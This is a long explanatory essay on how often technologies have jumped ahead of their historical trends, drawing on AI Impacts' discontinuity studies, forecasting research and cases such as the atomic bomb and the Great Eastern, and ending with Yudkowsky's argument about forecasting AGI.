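Someone could have used a textbook formula to estimate the size of this jump more than a decade in advance. The V-2 rockets that Germany fired in the Second World War flew about 320 kilometres, several times as fast as any aircraft of the day, but they did not count towards the transatlantic record because they could not cross the ocean. Range grows with the square of speed, so a missile with eight times the range of a V-2 must fly almost three times as fast. The date was harder to predict because the Soviet Union did not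 publish the progress of its missile programme.

### The chain reaction

Nuclear weapons are the most commonly cited example of a sudden breakthrough. The necessary discoveries took only a few years. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they can enter an atom's nucleus without being repelled. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could keep multiplying on its own. He did not know whether any element would do this. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nuclei were splitting into lighter ones, a process they named fission. Within months, several groups showed that each fission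 also released more than one new neutron.

Whether a chain reaction keeps going depends on the neutron multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another fission. The rest escape, or other atoms absorb them. If a million fissions occur in one generation, n generations later the number is a million times kⁿ. The table shows the thousandth generation.

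| k | Fissions in the thousandth generation |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 43 |
| 0.999 | about 370,000 |
| 1 | 1 million |
| 1.001 | about 2.7 million |
| 1.01 | about 21 billion |

Raising k by 2 per cent, from 0.99 to 1.01, turns a reaction that would almost die out into one that grows 21,000-fold.

Physicists can raise k gradually by enlarging a lump of uranium. Neutrons cause fissions inside the lump and escape through its surface. As the lump grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. At the critical mass, k reaches 1. This mass depends on the material's purity, shape and density, and on whether anything around it reflects neutrons back.

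In Chicago on 2 December 1942, a team led by Enrico Fermi brought the first reactor, a large stack of graphite and uranium, to a k of about 1.0006, meaning that each fission caused an average of about 1.0006 more. The reaction doubled roughly every two minutes, slowly enough to control by hand, because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge seconds after the fission that produces them. The physicists could predict which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining by measuring the stack's response to an outside source of neutrons as they added layers. When k is below 1, each fission that the source sets off leads to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − k) fissions before the chain dies out, which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999.

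In a bomb, k is well above 1 and a generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second. If the number of fissions doubles with each generation, about eighty generations can split a kilogram of uranium in less than a microsecond. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August.

### How large the nuclear jump was, and in what

The usual measure of an explosive's power for its weight is the relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same work as one kilogram of the explosive. The best available factor rose from around 0.5 to 2 in about a thousand years before 1945. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, reached about 4,500. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, describes this as less than two doublings in 1,100 years, followed by more than eleven at once. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic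 trends in explosives* calculates that the bomb came about 7,000 years earlier than the past rate of improvement would predict, or more than 3,000 years earlier under a different choice of past trend.

AI Impacts attributes the size of this jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Chemical explosives rearrange the electrons around atoms, while fission releases energy from the nucleus, where much stronger forces act. Splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium releases about 80 million megajoules, while a kilogram of TNT releases 4.6. Fat Man used only a tiny part of this advantage, because the bomb weighed more than four tonnes and only about one kilogram of its plutonium split. People often attribute the jump to the chain reaction, which has an obvious threshold. That threshold explains why a bomb suddenly works, but not why it is thousands of times as powerful as TNT.

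The energy gap alone does not explain why engineers, who often start with a poor version of a new technology, did not first build a nuclear bomb slightly better than TNT and then improve it. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace argues that the critical mass prevented this. Designers could make a weaker bomb by using less material or containing it less well, but these changes tend to stop the chain reaction altogether. On this view, even people who had known about fission for centuries and spent very little on it each year would have gone straight from no nuclear weapons to powerful ones.

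A reader of Grace's essay objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium can "fizzle", blowing itself apart before much of the material has reacted. The United States also built a small weapon, the Davy Crockett, with a yield equal to only about 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed around 23 kilograms, so it still released roughly 400 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. Whether weak bombs could have made progress more gradual depends on whether they would have been much easier to make in 1945, which the essay does not settle. The need for a critical mass made a gradual start unlikely, but it did not rule out every intermediate weapon.

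The jump disappears if the measure is cost. AI Impacts compared what different explosives cost for the energy of one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | about $10,400 |
| One more atomic bomb, mid-1940s | $16,800 |
| Average of the first nine atomic bombs, with development costs | $111,000 |
| Planned American weapons, 2013 | $400 |

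These figures are rough. The conventional prices cover only the explosive material, so they are too low to compare fairly with the price of a complete bomb. The price of one more atomic bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot carrying Fat Man tells an admiral that it cost "about $25 million". Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the first nuclear weapons were a cheaper source of explosive energy. In 1945, an army that wanted the most explosive energy for its money would have seen little reason to switch to them.

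AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a general reason for such a difference. People search hard for ways to improve what they care about most, and they can usually find many small improvements, so progress on those measures tends to be smooth. People care a good deal about the cost of explosives, and less about their power for a given weight. However, one case with such poor price data is weak evidence for a general pattern. A military planner might also care very much about weight, because a single aircraft could now do what had taken hundreds.

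### What wartime money and secrecy changed

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, cost $2 billion over several years, equal to about 1 per cent of one year's national output. Martin and Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that very little of this paid for nuclear physics, most of which scientists had worked out before the project began in 1942. The money went mainly on engineering: separating the rare form of uranium that splits easily, manufacturing plutonium, and finding a way to detonate it.

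Explosives improved slowly for centuries and then very fast once a government spent a fortune on them, but Grace doubts that the spending caused the jump. If no weak nuclear bomb was possible, the first one would have been enormously powerful whenever it came, and the money mostly determined the date. About half of the money went on enriching uranium by several methods in parallel, which is an expensive way to save time, and other countries later built nuclear weapons for much less. The critical mass may also explain why governments had to spend so much before they got anything, because a fraction of a critical mass does not make a smaller bomb. Grace calls these explanations speculative and accepts one coincidence, that physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history.

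Whether someone could have foreseen the atomic bomb depends on the year and on what that person knew. The history of explosives would not have helped at any date. Before December 1938, even physicists had no reason to expect a bomb, because nobody knew that uranium could split. By 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, could estimate that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of pure uranium-235, the rare form. Their figure was far too low, but it led the British government to investigate, and from then on a small number of people could follow both the input and an estimate of the threshold. Nearly everyone else learned of the bomb on the day the United States used it on Hiroshima.

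Fission was discovered less than seven years before the first atomic bomb test. That is a short lag for a major technology, but it was long enough for physicists to forecast the bomb and for governments to decide to build it. The public had no such warning because the relevant evidence was kept secret.

### A new kind of superconductor

With nuclear weapons there were a few years between the discovery and its largest effect. With superconductors there were only months.

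A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the effect in 1911, in mercury cooled to 4.2 kelvin (kelvin count up from absolute zero, at −273 °C). They then looked for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, which are easier to maintain. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record temperature rose by only 0.41 kelvin a year and was still below 30 kelvin in early 1986. The accepted theory, published in 1957, seemed to put the limit at about 30 kelvin.

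Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller stopped working with metal alloys in 1983 and turned to ceramics containing copper and oxygen. In 1986 they found one that became superconducting at 35 kelvin. This surprised theorists, but it was only 26 years ahead of a rather uneven trend, and Grace does not count it as a clear departure. The large jump came in 1987, when a related ceramic containing yttrium became superconducting at 93 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the old trend. That is above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, 77 kelvin, so users could cool it much more cheaply than earlier superconductors.

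The record temperature for superconductivity jumped because researchers found a new family of materials with much higher thresholds, the temperatures at which their resistance vanishes. The existence of a threshold does not explain the jump, because earlier superconductors had thresholds too, and the record had risen slowly among them.

No one could have predicted this by measuring past progress. The trend pointed to slow gains, and the theory suggested that even those would soon stop. An observer could have learned that two researchers were testing unusual ceramics, but not that these would work any better than the many other materials people had tried. After the first result, physicists knew of an almost unexplored family of materials in which the supposed limit did not hold. They could reasonably expect further records, and other laboratories quickly began to look for them.

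Grace suggests that a discontinuity may often mark the start of a faster rate of progress. Superconductors support this for only a few years. AI Impacts gives a rate of 5.7 kelvin a year after 1986, but its data run to 2015 and include hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts only under enormous pressure. At ordinary pressure, a new family of materials raised the record from 35 to 133 kelvin by 1993, or 14 kelvin a year. That record stood for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. Sabine's Newsletter reports that researchers in Texas have since raised it to 151 kelvin. A gain of 18 kelvin in over three decades is about half a kelvin a year, close to the rate before 1986.

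### Paying for an extreme

A record can also jump because somebody makes a trade-off that nobody had thought worthwhile before. They may spend more money, or accept an object that is worse at other things it would normally need to do well.

In 1918 the German army shelled Paris from about 75 miles away with a gun built for the purpose. The Paris Gun fired small shells, wore out its barrel quickly, and was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. The army wanted to frighten Parisians, so the gun needed long range but did not have to be good in other respects. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted one.

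A shell fired at Paris by the Paris Gun rose to a height of 42.3 kilometres. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) counts this as a discontinuity of 227 years in the height of man-made objects, but the figure is probably wrong because the data seem to omit important weather balloons. The group warned that its altitude data were especially likely to be incomplete. *TWENTY-THREE MILES HIGH* (1914), a report in New Zealand's King Country Chronicle, describes an unmanned balloon from Pavia, in Italy, that had recently reached 37 kilometres. It gives the previous balloon record as 30.4 kilometres, set in South Dakota in 1910. A photograph in the archive of NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, shows the launch of balloons that reached 23.87 kilometres in 1913. The Pavia figure comes from a single press report, but if it is right, the shell rose only 14 per cent higher than an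 earlier object. Even if it is wrong, the shell rose only about 39 per cent higher than the 1910 balloon, so most of the supposed jump in altitude comes from a gap in the data.

The gun was still a real advance in range, which is what its builders wanted. It could fire about 130 kilometres, while an earlier German heavy gun nicknamed "Max" could manage 47.5. Much of the gain follows from the rule that made the intercontinental missile fast. The Paris Gun's shells left the barrel at up to 1,640 metres per second and Max's at up to 1,040. That is 1.6 times the speed, and its square is 2.5, close to the actual increase in range of 2.7 times. (Air resistance makes this only an approximate check.)

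An artillery engineer could have calculated that a gun with a longer barrel and a faster shell would reach Paris. But nobody could have predicted the date of the first shelling from a trend, because it depended on a decision the army kept secret. When the first shells landed, Parisians thought a high-flying airship was bombing them.

The George Washington Bridge in New York was just as extreme for its time, but its builders planned it in public. It opened in 1931 with a main span of about 3,500 feet. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* reports this as a discontinuity of 132 years. The figure depends heavily on how one draws the trend, since spans have grown very unevenly. The bridge remained a discontinuity under each of the few alternative trends the group tried.

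Demand explains at least part of the jump in span length. Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC* describes public pressure for new crossings as suburbs spread and car ownership grew, and the creation in 1921 of a public authority to build them. Ammann's 1924 design had a main span more than twice as long as that of any earlier suspension bridge. A smaller first attempt would have been difficult because the towers stood close to the two shores, so the width of the Hudson largely determined the length of the span, much as the width of the Atlantic determined the range an aircraft needed to cross it.

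Besides money, the bridge depended on Ammann's use of a theory that long, heavy decks need less stiffening than engineers had thought. The upper deck was only 12 feet thick, so its length was about 350 times its thickness, when 60 times was usual. The bridge therefore combined unusual demand with a new design method, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

Anyone interested could have foreseen this jump. According to Bridges & Tunnels' *George Washington Bridge*, planners had considered a road bridge over the lower Hudson as early as 1906, and Ammann's design was seven years old when the bridge opened. Anyone who read the plans would have known the span's length almost to the foot, even though extrapolating from past spans would have given a badly wrong estimate.

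Later records may help distinguish a jump that someone simply paid for from one that reflects a wider advance. No projectile rose higher than the Paris Gun's shells until a V-2 did so in 1942. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s about five times as heavy as any before it, lost money for years, and on many measures no one built a larger ship for about forty years. In both cases, few others wanted to pay for the same extreme. By contrast, the Golden Gate Bridge beat the George Washington Bridge's span by 700 feet only six years later.

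### Discovery, patience and access

Only the atomic bomb and the new superconductors depended on a scientific discovery that nobody could have scheduled. Those discoveries gave physicists more than six years' notice of the bomb and months' notice of the 93-kelvin superconductor. The bomb took longer because its builders needed factories to make the material, whereas a chemist could mix a new ceramic in an ordinary laboratory. The amount of notice therefore depends heavily on how much people still have to build after the discovery.

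Transatlantic flight and the intercontinental missile needed no comparable discovery. Aircraft and rockets were already fast, and the jump came once engineers had improved them enough to cover the distance. These are the clearest cases of gradual improvement producing a sudden result. They are also the easiest to forecast, because the required range was known in advance. The Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge needed more than gradual improvement, because someone also had to decide that building something so extreme was worth the cost.

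People could use the available warning only if they had access to it. Aircraft records and bridge plans were public, but German artillery designs, Soviet missile tests and the work on the atomic bomb were secret. Secrecy sometimes leaves a trace, however. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin.

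## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

Estimating a base rate for sudden advances requires choosing a set of technologies, including ones that improved smoothly, and counting the jumps by a fixed rule. Famous cases such as the atomic bomb cannot supply that rate. AI Impacts made the most direct attempt to estimate it, between 2015 and 2020. Economists and marketing researchers have also studied how technologies improve, using samples not chosen for their jumps.

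### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group began by collecting about ninety suggested examples from acquaintances, questions on Facebook and Quora, and image searches for graphs with an abrupt rise. The group also offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. By the end of 2019, researchers had still not finished with about fifty of the suggestions, and they had set many aside because they could not find data.

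For each technology, the researchers then chose something to measure. A new cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, might change how much cotton a worker cleans in a day, what the cleaning costs, how many workers are injured, or the price of cotton. The researchers preferred measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and that they could find records for. They left out measures contrived to contain a jump and measures nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

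For every new record they asked how long the old trend would have taken to reach it. If past progress followed a straight line, the calculation is:

discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly rate − years elapsed

In the group's example, the last record was 600 units, and progress had averaged 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development reached 800 units. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five of those years had already passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

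Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, which makes the trend exponential. Equal ratios then count as equal progress, and the formula uses logarithms:

discontinuity in years = ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate) − years elapsed

If the record of 600 had been growing by 2 per cent a year, the step to 800 would equal 14.5 years of growth. Subtracting five years would leave a discontinuity of only 9.5 years.

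AI Impacts counts an advance as a discontinuity if it is more than ten years ahead of its trend, and as a large one if it is at least a hundred years ahead. A researcher then judges whether the discontinuity is robust, meaning that the past trend was clear enough to show that the new point falls outside it. The group's figures for book production, for example, are 50 or 100 years apart and vary widely, so a point a century ahead of the best guess is not very surprising.

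Identifying the past trend also takes judgement. Researchers assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly followed another curve. When progress sped up, they started a new trend at the third fast point. A third leap in quick succession therefore had to beat the new, faster rate to count as a jump.

### What the search found

The investigation covered 38 trends in 21 areas. AI Impacts reports these counts:

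| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All discontinuities | 88 | 39 |
| Robust discontinuities | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one discontinuity | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with at least one robust discontinuity | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

More than three-quarters of the 88 discontinuities were judged not to be robust, because the trends they departed from were too short, sparse or noisy to extrapolate with confidence.

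AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014, later updated) traces the 14 large, robust discontinuities to only ten events. The earliest, the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, dates from about 2650 BC and counts three times because the group tracked the height of structures in several overlapping ways. The steamship *Great Eastern* counts twice, for cargo capacity and for weight, and so does the first non-stop transatlantic flight, for carrying passengers and for carrying weapons. The other seven events are two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun, the atomic bomb, the intercontinental missile and the superconductor of 1987.

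Related trends share events, so the 12 trends are not independent pieces of evidence. Nine of the 21 areas contain a large, robust jump. At least one of the nine is doubtful, because the Paris Gun's altitude record probably reflects missing data on balloons. Grace expects errors of this kind but would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three events.

On average, each trend had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity, but such discontinuities supplied about 14 per cent of the total progress in an average trend. These figures are consistent because each jump is so big. If a trend runs for a thousand years and has one jump worth a century of progress, it makes 1,100 years' worth of progress in total, and the jump accounts for 9 per cent. If the jump is worth about 160 years, it accounts for 14 per cent.

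The yearly rate of jumps depends on the averaging method. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and took the mean. Pooling the years from all the trends instead lowers the rate to about 0.02 per cent. The group warns that this figure depends heavily on how many trends include thousands of years of ancient history with poor data.

AI Impacts called the base rate "extremely low" before it had done most of this work, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. By 2020 Grace thought jumps were more common than they had first seemed, though "still not that common". Grace had at first taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed. The team later received better suggestions and came across jumps where it was not looking for them, which suggested that its early searches had been ineffective. Using a more systematic method, the team also found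 many jumps that look unremarkable on a graph, and Grace is unsure how much those matter.

### Where jumps appeared and where they did not

Some famous inventions did not cause a jump in the recorded trends. Penicillin became an important treatment for syphilis, and American deaths from the disease fell steeply around the time it arrived. But the fastest fall began slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely, and neither deaths nor cases jumped ahead of their earlier trend by as much as ten years. The older drug seems to have worked about as well for patients who took it, and penicillin's main advantage was that it was far less unpleasant to take.

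Particle accelerators improved smoothly on all three measures the group tried. Telecommunications also improved smoothly from 1840 to 2015, a period that includes the change from copper cables to optical fibre, when measured by the amount of information a link can carry multiplied by the distance it carries it. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which many people credit with transforming the American cotton industry, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of an unreliable trend. American cotton production was growing just as fast before the gin.

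Discontinuities were concentrated in what the group calls product features, which are desirable qualities of a usable object other than its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this type averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Technical measures, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator, averaged 1.0. None of the six trends closer to a product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, contained a large discontinuity.

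This fits the idea that steady effort makes progress smooth on the features people care about, while a builder who wants an extreme result can push a secondary feature far ahead. However, several of the product features overlap, such as the height of buildings and the height of free-standing structures. The group also counted non-robust discontinuities here, so noise may explain part of the difference. All ten trends whose shape seemed sometimes linear and sometimes exponential contained discontinuities, while trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to contain one. Discontinuities were therefore most common where researchers had the most trouble determining the past trend.

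Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress had changed sharply at least once. In 14 of them, at least one of these changes coincided with a discontinuity. Grace therefore suggests that a jump often marks the start of faster progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

One reason for caution is that the method can make a change in growth rate look like a jump. The maximum brightness of artificial light rose by about half a per cent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90 per cent a year for 65 years. One year of growth at the new rate equals about 129 years at the old one, so even if brightness had switched smoothly to faster growth, the next yearly record would have appeared as a jump of more than a century.

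The 14 cases also show only that sharp changes in the rate of growth usually come with a jump, not that jumps usually lead to lasting faster growth. The *Great Eastern* did not start a run of larger ships. The Pyramid of Djoser did start a run of taller structures, but a short one. The tallest structures had taken about seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. Djoser's pyramid reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century four more pyramids had raised the record to 146.5 metres. Nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

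### One ship and several trends

The *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in 1858, shows how much the size of a jump depends on the assumed trend. No long record exists for ships in general, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the largest ships of the Royal Navy. By an old measure of cargo capacity, the *Great Eastern* came to 22,990 tons, while the largest navy ship until then, launched six years earlier, came to 3,759. AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of 416 years if it treats past growth as exponential.

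The rate of past growth depends on where one starts measuring it. The group's tonnage figures give these results for some other choices:

| Assumed past trend in tonnage | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| Straight line, measured from 1701 | about 1,540 |
| Exponential, measured from 1701 | about 390 |
| Exponential, measured from 1804 | about 210 |
| Exponential, measured from 1839 | about 120 |
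| Hyperbola | 11 |

Every straight line or exponential in the table puts the *Great Eastern* more than a century ahead of its time. The hyperbola, a curve that steepens so quickly that it reaches infinity at a definite date, gives a very different answer. AI Impacts found that one divided by the cube of tonnage had fallen in a roughly straight line that would reach zero in about 1869, when the hyperbola predicts infinitely large ships. Measured by weight instead of cargo capacity, the *Great Eastern* is about 400 years ahead of an exponential and 13 years ahead of a hyperbola.

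The hyperbola fits the navy's earlier ships well, so someone in 1857 could have defended it. But it rules out a large discontinuity. Because the curve reaches infinite size in 1869, a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years early, whatever its size. The prediction was also badly wrong. No one built a ship longer than the Great Eastern until 1899, one with greater internal volume until 1901, or one that could carry more passengers until 1913.

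Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who studied the same ship separately, measured the jump by how long other builders took to catch up. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the *Great Eastern* about 40 years ahead in length. The ship was not quite twice as long as earlier passenger ships but had several times their volume. Careful analysts can therefore describe the same ship as 11, 40 or 400 years ahead of its time.

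Sempere found the same problem in the record for travelling round the world. In 1961 the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin did it in 108 minutes, about 31 hours faster than the previous record. If one counts hours saved, the trend before 1961 was about six hours a year, and Gagarin was only one year ahead of it. If one counts ratios, so that every halving of the time counts equally, he was 27.5 years ahead. Only the second result passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Ratios are also the more sensible measure, because a straight-line trend would soon predict negative journey times.

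When a measure starts at zero, the first example is always infinitely many years ahead of the trend, whichever curve is used. AI Impacts therefore calculates a discontinuity only when there are at least two earlier data points.

Despite this freedom of choice, the count can show how often a measure that someone was already tracking departs from a clear trend. Some people think the freedom makes the exercise useless. A commenter on another of Sempere's essays argues that anyone who digs through enough archives will find some measure on which an event looks continuous. The commenter would rather ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond to them, and gives the example of how European progress in shipbuilding looked to the Aztecs. This is a fair criticism of claims that history is "really" smooth, but it concerns surprise rather than jumps in a trend.

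### Why the rate is a loose upper bound

AI Impacts asked people for technologies that had jumped, then looked for measures that would show the jump. It found a large, robust jump in 32 per cent of the trends in its sample, but this rate can't be generalised to all technological trends. The group describes its sample as heavily skewed towards jumps and treats the rate as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

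A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and people suggest 10 of those 20 to researchers, along with 20 smooth trends that only sounded dramatic. The researchers would find jumps in a third of the trends they examined, although only 2 per cent of all trends had one. Nobody can tell from AI Impacts' data how inflated its figure is, because the number of smooth trends that people passed over is unknown.

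Other errors make jumps look rarer than they were. The researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and could have missed jumps outside that period. They also excluded real jumps when the earlier data were too poor to establish a trend. These omissions probably had a smaller effect than searching for jumps on purpose, but they are one reason to treat the bound as approximate.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. Sempere read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. Sempere classed 12 of the 19 discontinuities as big, so 24 per cent of the sample had a big discontinuity.

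These are one person's impressions rather than measurements, and Sempere admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies, which allows a partial check. One of its researchers replied that Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausibly big discontinuities, whereas AI Impacts had confirmed three, all large and robust. If the same share of Sempere's 12 big cases held up, about five of the 50 technologies would have a large, robust jump. Sempere had assumed that a third would hold up, which gives four, or 8 per cent.

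For technologies that do jump, Sempere estimates the chance of a jump at about 1 per cent a year, based on 11 cases in which it came an average of 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if the technology was older. Multiplying by 8 per cent gives a little under 0.1 per cent a year for technologies in general, almost exactly AI Impacts' figure. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sempere's result depends on the assumed third and counts technologies, each of which has many possible measures, while AI Impacts counts individual trends. A list of notable technologies is also likely to contain more jumps than a random sample of everything people make. Still, the two estimates are not radically different, even though they come from quite different samples.

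### What statistical studies found

Researchers who want to predict prices or performance have less reason to choose dramatic cases. Their results differ partly because of what they measure.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, studied 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology they recorded the best product on sale each year. This gave them 804 years of data, counting each technology separately. They proposed a model called Step And Wait, in which performance stays flat, rises in a step, then stays flat again.

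To test the model, they hid the last five years of each record and tried to predict them. The model's median error was 0.20 on their scale, compared with 0.45 for an exponential curve. Assuming no improvement at all gave 0.24, so over five years it was more accurate than the exponential curve.

Sood and colleagues define a step as any improvement, "however small", so a technology can improve entirely in steps without ever jumping ahead of its trend. By their estimates, incandescent bulbs improved by about 12 per cent every 20 years, and magnetic storage by about 42 per cent every 15 months. Neither pattern would produce a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. AI Impacts takes the number of years of progress a step represents and subtracts the years since the previous step. The result is zero for an average step after an average wait, and it must be more than ten years for the step to count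 as a discontinuity.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used costs instead of performance. They gathered records for 66 technologies, chosen mainly because the data were available, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They model the logarithm of cost in year t, written y(t), as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. For solar panels, μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15. Their cost falls by about 10 per cent in an average year, but a rise of 5 per cent or a fall of 22 per cent is not unusual. Shocks have lasting effects, so forecasts are less certain for years further ahead. After an unusually large fall, for example, cost continues from its new, lower level instead of returning to the old trend line.

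Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from past dates. They estimated μ and K from the previous five yearly changes, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs. Once they allowed for the tendency of years of fast progress to follow one another, the errors grew with time roughly as the model predicts. Extreme errors were not noticeably more frequent than the model implies. Some trends did undergo lasting changes, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

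The model helps explain why so many of AI Impacts' discontinuities were not robust. Aluminium costs fell by only about 2 per cent a year, while a typical shock was 8 per cent. A one-year fall that put aluminium ten years ahead of its trend would therefore be a shock of about 2.5 standard deviations. Ordinary noise produces a shock that large in about 0.6 per cent of years, so a 40-year record has roughly a one in five chance of containing one. For solar panels, a jump to 100 years ahead of the trend would be a shock of 67 standard deviations, which noise would never produce.

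Farmer and Lafond's results are compatible with AI Impacts' rate of 0.1 per cent a year. A few century-sized jumps would have produced wildly wrong forecasts, but the 53 records contain only about 950 year-to-year changes. At AI Impacts' rate, one would expect about one large, robust jump among them, and there is nearly a 40 per cent chance of finding none. Neither this sample nor the 804 years that Sood and colleagues collected is large enough to distinguish a rate of 0.1 per cent from zero, though both make a rate of 1 per cent hard to believe, at least for technologies like these.

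The samples also leave out the cases where jumps are most likely. Farmer and Lafond labelled 39 of their 53 technologies as chemicals, and they measured cost, on which even the atomic bomb made no clear jump. Like Sood and colleagues, they followed each technology separately. AI Impacts often followed a task, such as crossing the Atlantic, and several of its largest jumps came when a new technology took over the task from an old one. Separate graphs for liners and aircraft would show two fairly smooth trends and no jump in 1919. The studies are consistent with each other, but they mostly answer different questions. Progress within a single technology is usually steady enough to forecast, while the best way of doing a task can change abruptly.

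Using production data does not necessarily make these forecasts better. Wright's law, a common alternative to extrapolating over time, predicts that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that they usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Forecasters who track production will therefore usually be surprised by the same technologies as those who extrapolate over time.

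Technologies also improve at very different speeds. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021) describes work by Singh, Triulzi and Magee, who used patent data to predict improvement rates across all technologies and found wide differences between fields. In Farmer and Lafond's figures, the cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2 per cent a year and that of transistors by about 39 per cent.

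This is a problem for any count that measures jumps in years. Milk would be ten years ahead of its trend if it suddenly became 18 per cent cheaper than expected, but a transistor would have to become almost 150 times cheaper. For a hundred-year jump, transistor costs would have to fall by a factor of more than a billion trillion, which is hardly conceivable. AI Impacts' method therefore finds large discontinuities mainly in fields that had been progressing slowly, and finding none in a fast-moving field is weak evidence that progress there has been smooth in practice.

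### One measure or many

Even with an agreed rate, the probability of a jump depends on how many measures count. At 0.1 per cent a year, a single trend named in advance has about a 5 per cent chance of a large, robust jump within 50 years. If a forecaster cares about any of 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one jumps in that period is 63 per cent. Real measures are usually related, which lowers the figure, and the 0.1 per cent rate is probably too high.

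One commenter on Sempere's essay argues that a language model could follow the trend on a standard technical score and still jump in reasoning or in writing code, and that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. The argument is sound, but people have to list the important abilities beforehand. If they can choose the measure after seeing the result, they can find a jump in almost any technology.

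## What failed expert forecasts show

A jump above a past trend need not surprise anyone, as the George Washington Bridge showed. But other breakthroughs came soon after leading specialists called them impossible or far off. Several writers on AI cite these cases to argue that expert doubt is weak evidence that a technology is far away.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a detailed version of this argument. The title alludes to a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did nothing. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky attributes this to people's fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to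 leave, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. He expects no such alarm for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign of it until it exists.

Yudkowsky argues from history that major technologies "very often" still seem decades away five years before they arrive, sometimes even to the people building them. An expert who says "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do it", which can be true fifty years before a breakthrough or two years before. The date also depends on what the best-informed team knows, while most experts judge by their own knowledge and by how hard the work is with current tools. Yudkowsky concludes that people can rarely predict a breakthrough's timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

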